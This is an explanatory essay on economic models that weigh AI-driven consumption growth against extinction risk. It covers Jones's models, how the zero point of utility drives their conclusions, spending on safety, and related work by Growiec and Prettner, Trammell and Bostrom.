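Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Society chooses T, and then either everyone dies or everyone enjoys the higher consumption from then on.

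Death has a welfare of zero. A year of life has a welfare of

ū + ln(c),

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The logarithm is zero at today's consumption, so the outer constant ū (u-bar) is the welfare of a year of life today, in natural-log units. Society should choose T to make

e^(−δT) · (ū + gT)

as large as possible.

Another year of AI adds g to the welfare of the survivors, and it puts a fraction δ of everyone's whole welfare at risk. The extra year is worth having as long as δ · (ū + gT) is less than g. Society should therefore stop when ū + gT equals g/δ, at which point consumption is

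c* = exp(g/δ − ū).

If ū is already larger than g/δ, society should never start.

Jones sets ū at 6 for the United States, because a year of life there is worth about six years' consumption. He assumes AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year and tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up".

At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until ln(c) reaches 4. That takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction over that time. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At a 2% yearly risk, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should stop at once and accept no chance of extinction.

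### How the zero decides the answer

Jones always uses a constant of 6 for log utility, but his rule makes it easy to try others. The next table keeps growth at 10% and the extinction risk at 1% a year. It converts each constant into neutral consumption by dividing average American consumption, $40,000, by e^ū.

| Constant ū | Neutral consumption per year | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
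|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $733 | 60 | 403 | 45% |
| 6 | $99 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 8 | $13 | 20 | 7.4 | 18% |
| 10 | $1.82 | 0 | 1 | none, because society never uses the AI |

Each unit added to the constant shortens the use of AI by ten years. Estimates of neutral consumption from gambles, wages and surveys ranged from 38 cents to $5,000 a year, so the evidence doesn't rule out any of these rows. The six estimates that cluster between $124 and $425 would give a 34% to 42% chance of extinction.

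The same four constants hardly change the fraction of welfare kept with a tiny share of the universe, because the welfare of an ordinary life is a small part of the total. In Jones's model, by contrast, an ordinary life's welfare is most of what society puts at risk.

A routine update of the inputs can reverse one of Jones's results. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) again values a life at $10 million but puts yearly consumption at $56,000, so each of the remaining 40 years is worth about 4.5 years' consumption instead of 6. With a constant of 4.5 and a yearly risk of 2%, society should use the AI for five years instead of stopping at once. Doing so would raise consumption by 65% and carry a 9.5% chance of extinction.

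The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people. Under log utility, someone who consumes $4,000 a year, a tenth of the American average, has a welfare of 6 − 2.3 = 3.7. At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, that person would want 13 years of AI, accepting a 23% chance of extinction overall, while the average American would want none. Any single decision for everyone would therefore go against what at least one of them wants.

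### A single all-or-nothing decision

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI permanently, with an immediate chance of extinction, or does without it. Consumption grows by 10% a year with AI and by 2% without it. The model discounts future welfare by 2% a year to account for people's mortality and their preference for earlier benefits.

Adopting AI is the gamble from the start of this section, with death as the fallback. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. Under log utility, average discounted welfare is ū plus the ratio of the growth rate to the discount rate. If ū is 6, welfare is 6 + 1 = 7 without AI and 6 + 5 = 11 with it. Society should therefore adopt AI if the chance of survival is more than 7/11, or 64%, which means accepting a risk of up to 36%. Jones, who uses a curvature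 of 1.01 instead of 1, gets 35%.

The constant matters less in the second model. Setting it at 4 gives an acceptable risk of 44%, and setting it at 10 gives 27%. A constant of 10 rules out AI in the first model because each year of growth carries a fixed risk, and even the first year isn't worth that risk. In the second model, society takes a single risk and gets unlimited years of faster growth.

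### Steeper curves and longer lives

The acceptable risks fall sharply if welfare flattens faster than the logarithm. The next table gives Jones's results for three curvatures, all assuming that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The first column of results is for the yearly risk of 1%, and the others are for the all-or-nothing decision.

| Curvature | Yearly risk, 10% growth | Single risk, 10% growth | Single risk, unlimited consumption at once | Single risk, 10% growth and half the mortality |
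|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1.01 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, the welfare of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth could add only a sixth to the value of a year. People who expected no growth without AI would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death for such wealth. Ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. With logarithmic utility, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a curvature above 1.

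Where zero is set still matters on the steeper curve, but over a smaller range. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the acceptable chance of extinction is 7.6% if a year of life is worth four years' consumption, 2% if it is worth eight, and zero if it is worth ten. The same value of life also implies very different neutral levels of consumption on different curves. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, that level is $99 with the logarithm and about $5,700 with a curvature of 2.

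AI that extends lives is worth a much greater risk of extinction on every curve. In the last column, AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones describes this benefit as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live. Extra consumption has diminishing returns within each year of life, but adding years avoids this. In a simple case with no discounting and constant consumption, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double the length of every life.

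### A zero at one unit of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same trade-off with a different zero. They use the same family of curves as Weitzman but set welfare at zero when consumption C equals 1, which they describe as a minimum for subsistence. In one of their cases, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and society discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic welfare, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

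We can work out where their zero lies from the first of these results. Under log utility, the acceptable risk is 9.42 (the extra growth divided by the discount rate) divided by ln(C) + 10 (the average welfare with AI). For that risk to be 45.4%, ln(C) must be about 10.76, so present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. This looks like a yearly income in dollars, with the zero at $1 a year.

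With the logarithm, this zero is low but not outlandish. It makes a year of life worth almost 11 years' consumption. Using Jones's value of 6 instead would raise the acceptable risk from 45% to 59%. But with a curvature of 2, the same zero makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption. If people value it at six years' consumption, the acceptable risk is 7.8%, thousands of times higher than 0.001%.

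Growiec and Prettner conclude that society can tolerate almost no extinction risk when the curvature is well above 1. Higher curvature makes people more cautious, but most of the extreme caution comes from changing the curvature while keeping the zero fixed at one unit of consumption. Comparing curves requires resetting the constant for each one, as Jones does, so that they all give a year of life today the same value.

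### Spending on safety

Jones's later paper assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much it should spend to make extinction less likely, using a curvature of 2. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. Suppose the risk is 1% and people's remaining lives are worth 180 years of consumption. Even if 1% more spending lowered the risk by only 0.01%, society should spend 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, as much on safety as it does on consumption.

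In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years and that safety work could in principle remove half of this risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1%. In a third of them, the risk was so small or so hard to reduce that the best share was zero.

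These results give no weight to future generations. If people value the lives of one future generation as large as the present population, the result in the main case rises to 29.5%. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The zero matters here too, because it determines how much people lose by dying. The best share is 15.8% if a life is valued at $10 million, 8.3% at $5 million, and 20.2% at $15 million. The effect is milder than in the model of AI use, where a modest change in the constant can decide whether society should use AI at all.

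### Objections to the model

Jones points out several omissions in his model. It leaves out the possibility that society might be able to wait until AI becomes safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, which would be a reason to accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the difference. When some people die, the survivors can have children and the population recovers, but after extinction nobody is left to do so.

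Another problem is the assumption that society is safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models of growth and extinction in which stagnation carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress may produce ways of controlling them, and a richer society may be willing to pay more for safety. Faster growth could then lower the total risk, at least up to a point.

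Trammell doubts that people will always want more safety as they get richer. In Jones's main example, society stops using the AI because a year of life has become worth ten years' consumption instead of six. New goods could prevent that increase by making extra consumption more valuable. If a year of life stayed worth six years' consumption, a society facing a 1% yearly risk of extinction would never stop using the AI, even though it would almost certainly go extinct eventually.

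The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* criticises how Jones's all-or-nothing model treats population. In that model, doubling the population doubles total welfare, so a planner who expected AI to speed up population growth enough would accept almost any risk. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk in the post's version of the model is 52%. Taking the logarithm of the population lowers it to 36%.

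That change brings back the problem of the hidden zero. The acceptable risk is a ratio of two welfare totals, so adding a constant to the utility function changes it. The post sets the starting population at 1 on the grounds that such a constant makes no difference. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present population has no welfare on this scale, and any later growth looks enormous by comparison. Starting from eight billion people instead would make faster population growth worth far less.

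### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want AI far more capable than humans to be launched. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If only the number of years counts, launching the AI at once is better than never launching it as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

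Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If a year after AI is q times as good as a year now, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − 40 / (1,400 · q).

Saying that one year is q times as good as another requires a zero point for welfare. If AI makes people 55 times richer and welfare is logarithmic, q is 2 when Jones's constant is 4 and 1.4 when it is 10. The acceptable risk only falls from 98.6% to 98.0%, because the gain in years is so large that their quality hardly matters. If AI extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would be 67% with a constant of 4 and 52% with a constant of 10.

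Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. Some of its models use a power curve that gives extra years less weight the more of them a person already has, and counts having no years left as zero. That curve needs no outer constant, although comparing quality still requires a zero. Bostrom often finds it best to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Once life after AI is long or good enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes the best launch date, so the choice of zero has little effect on that advice.
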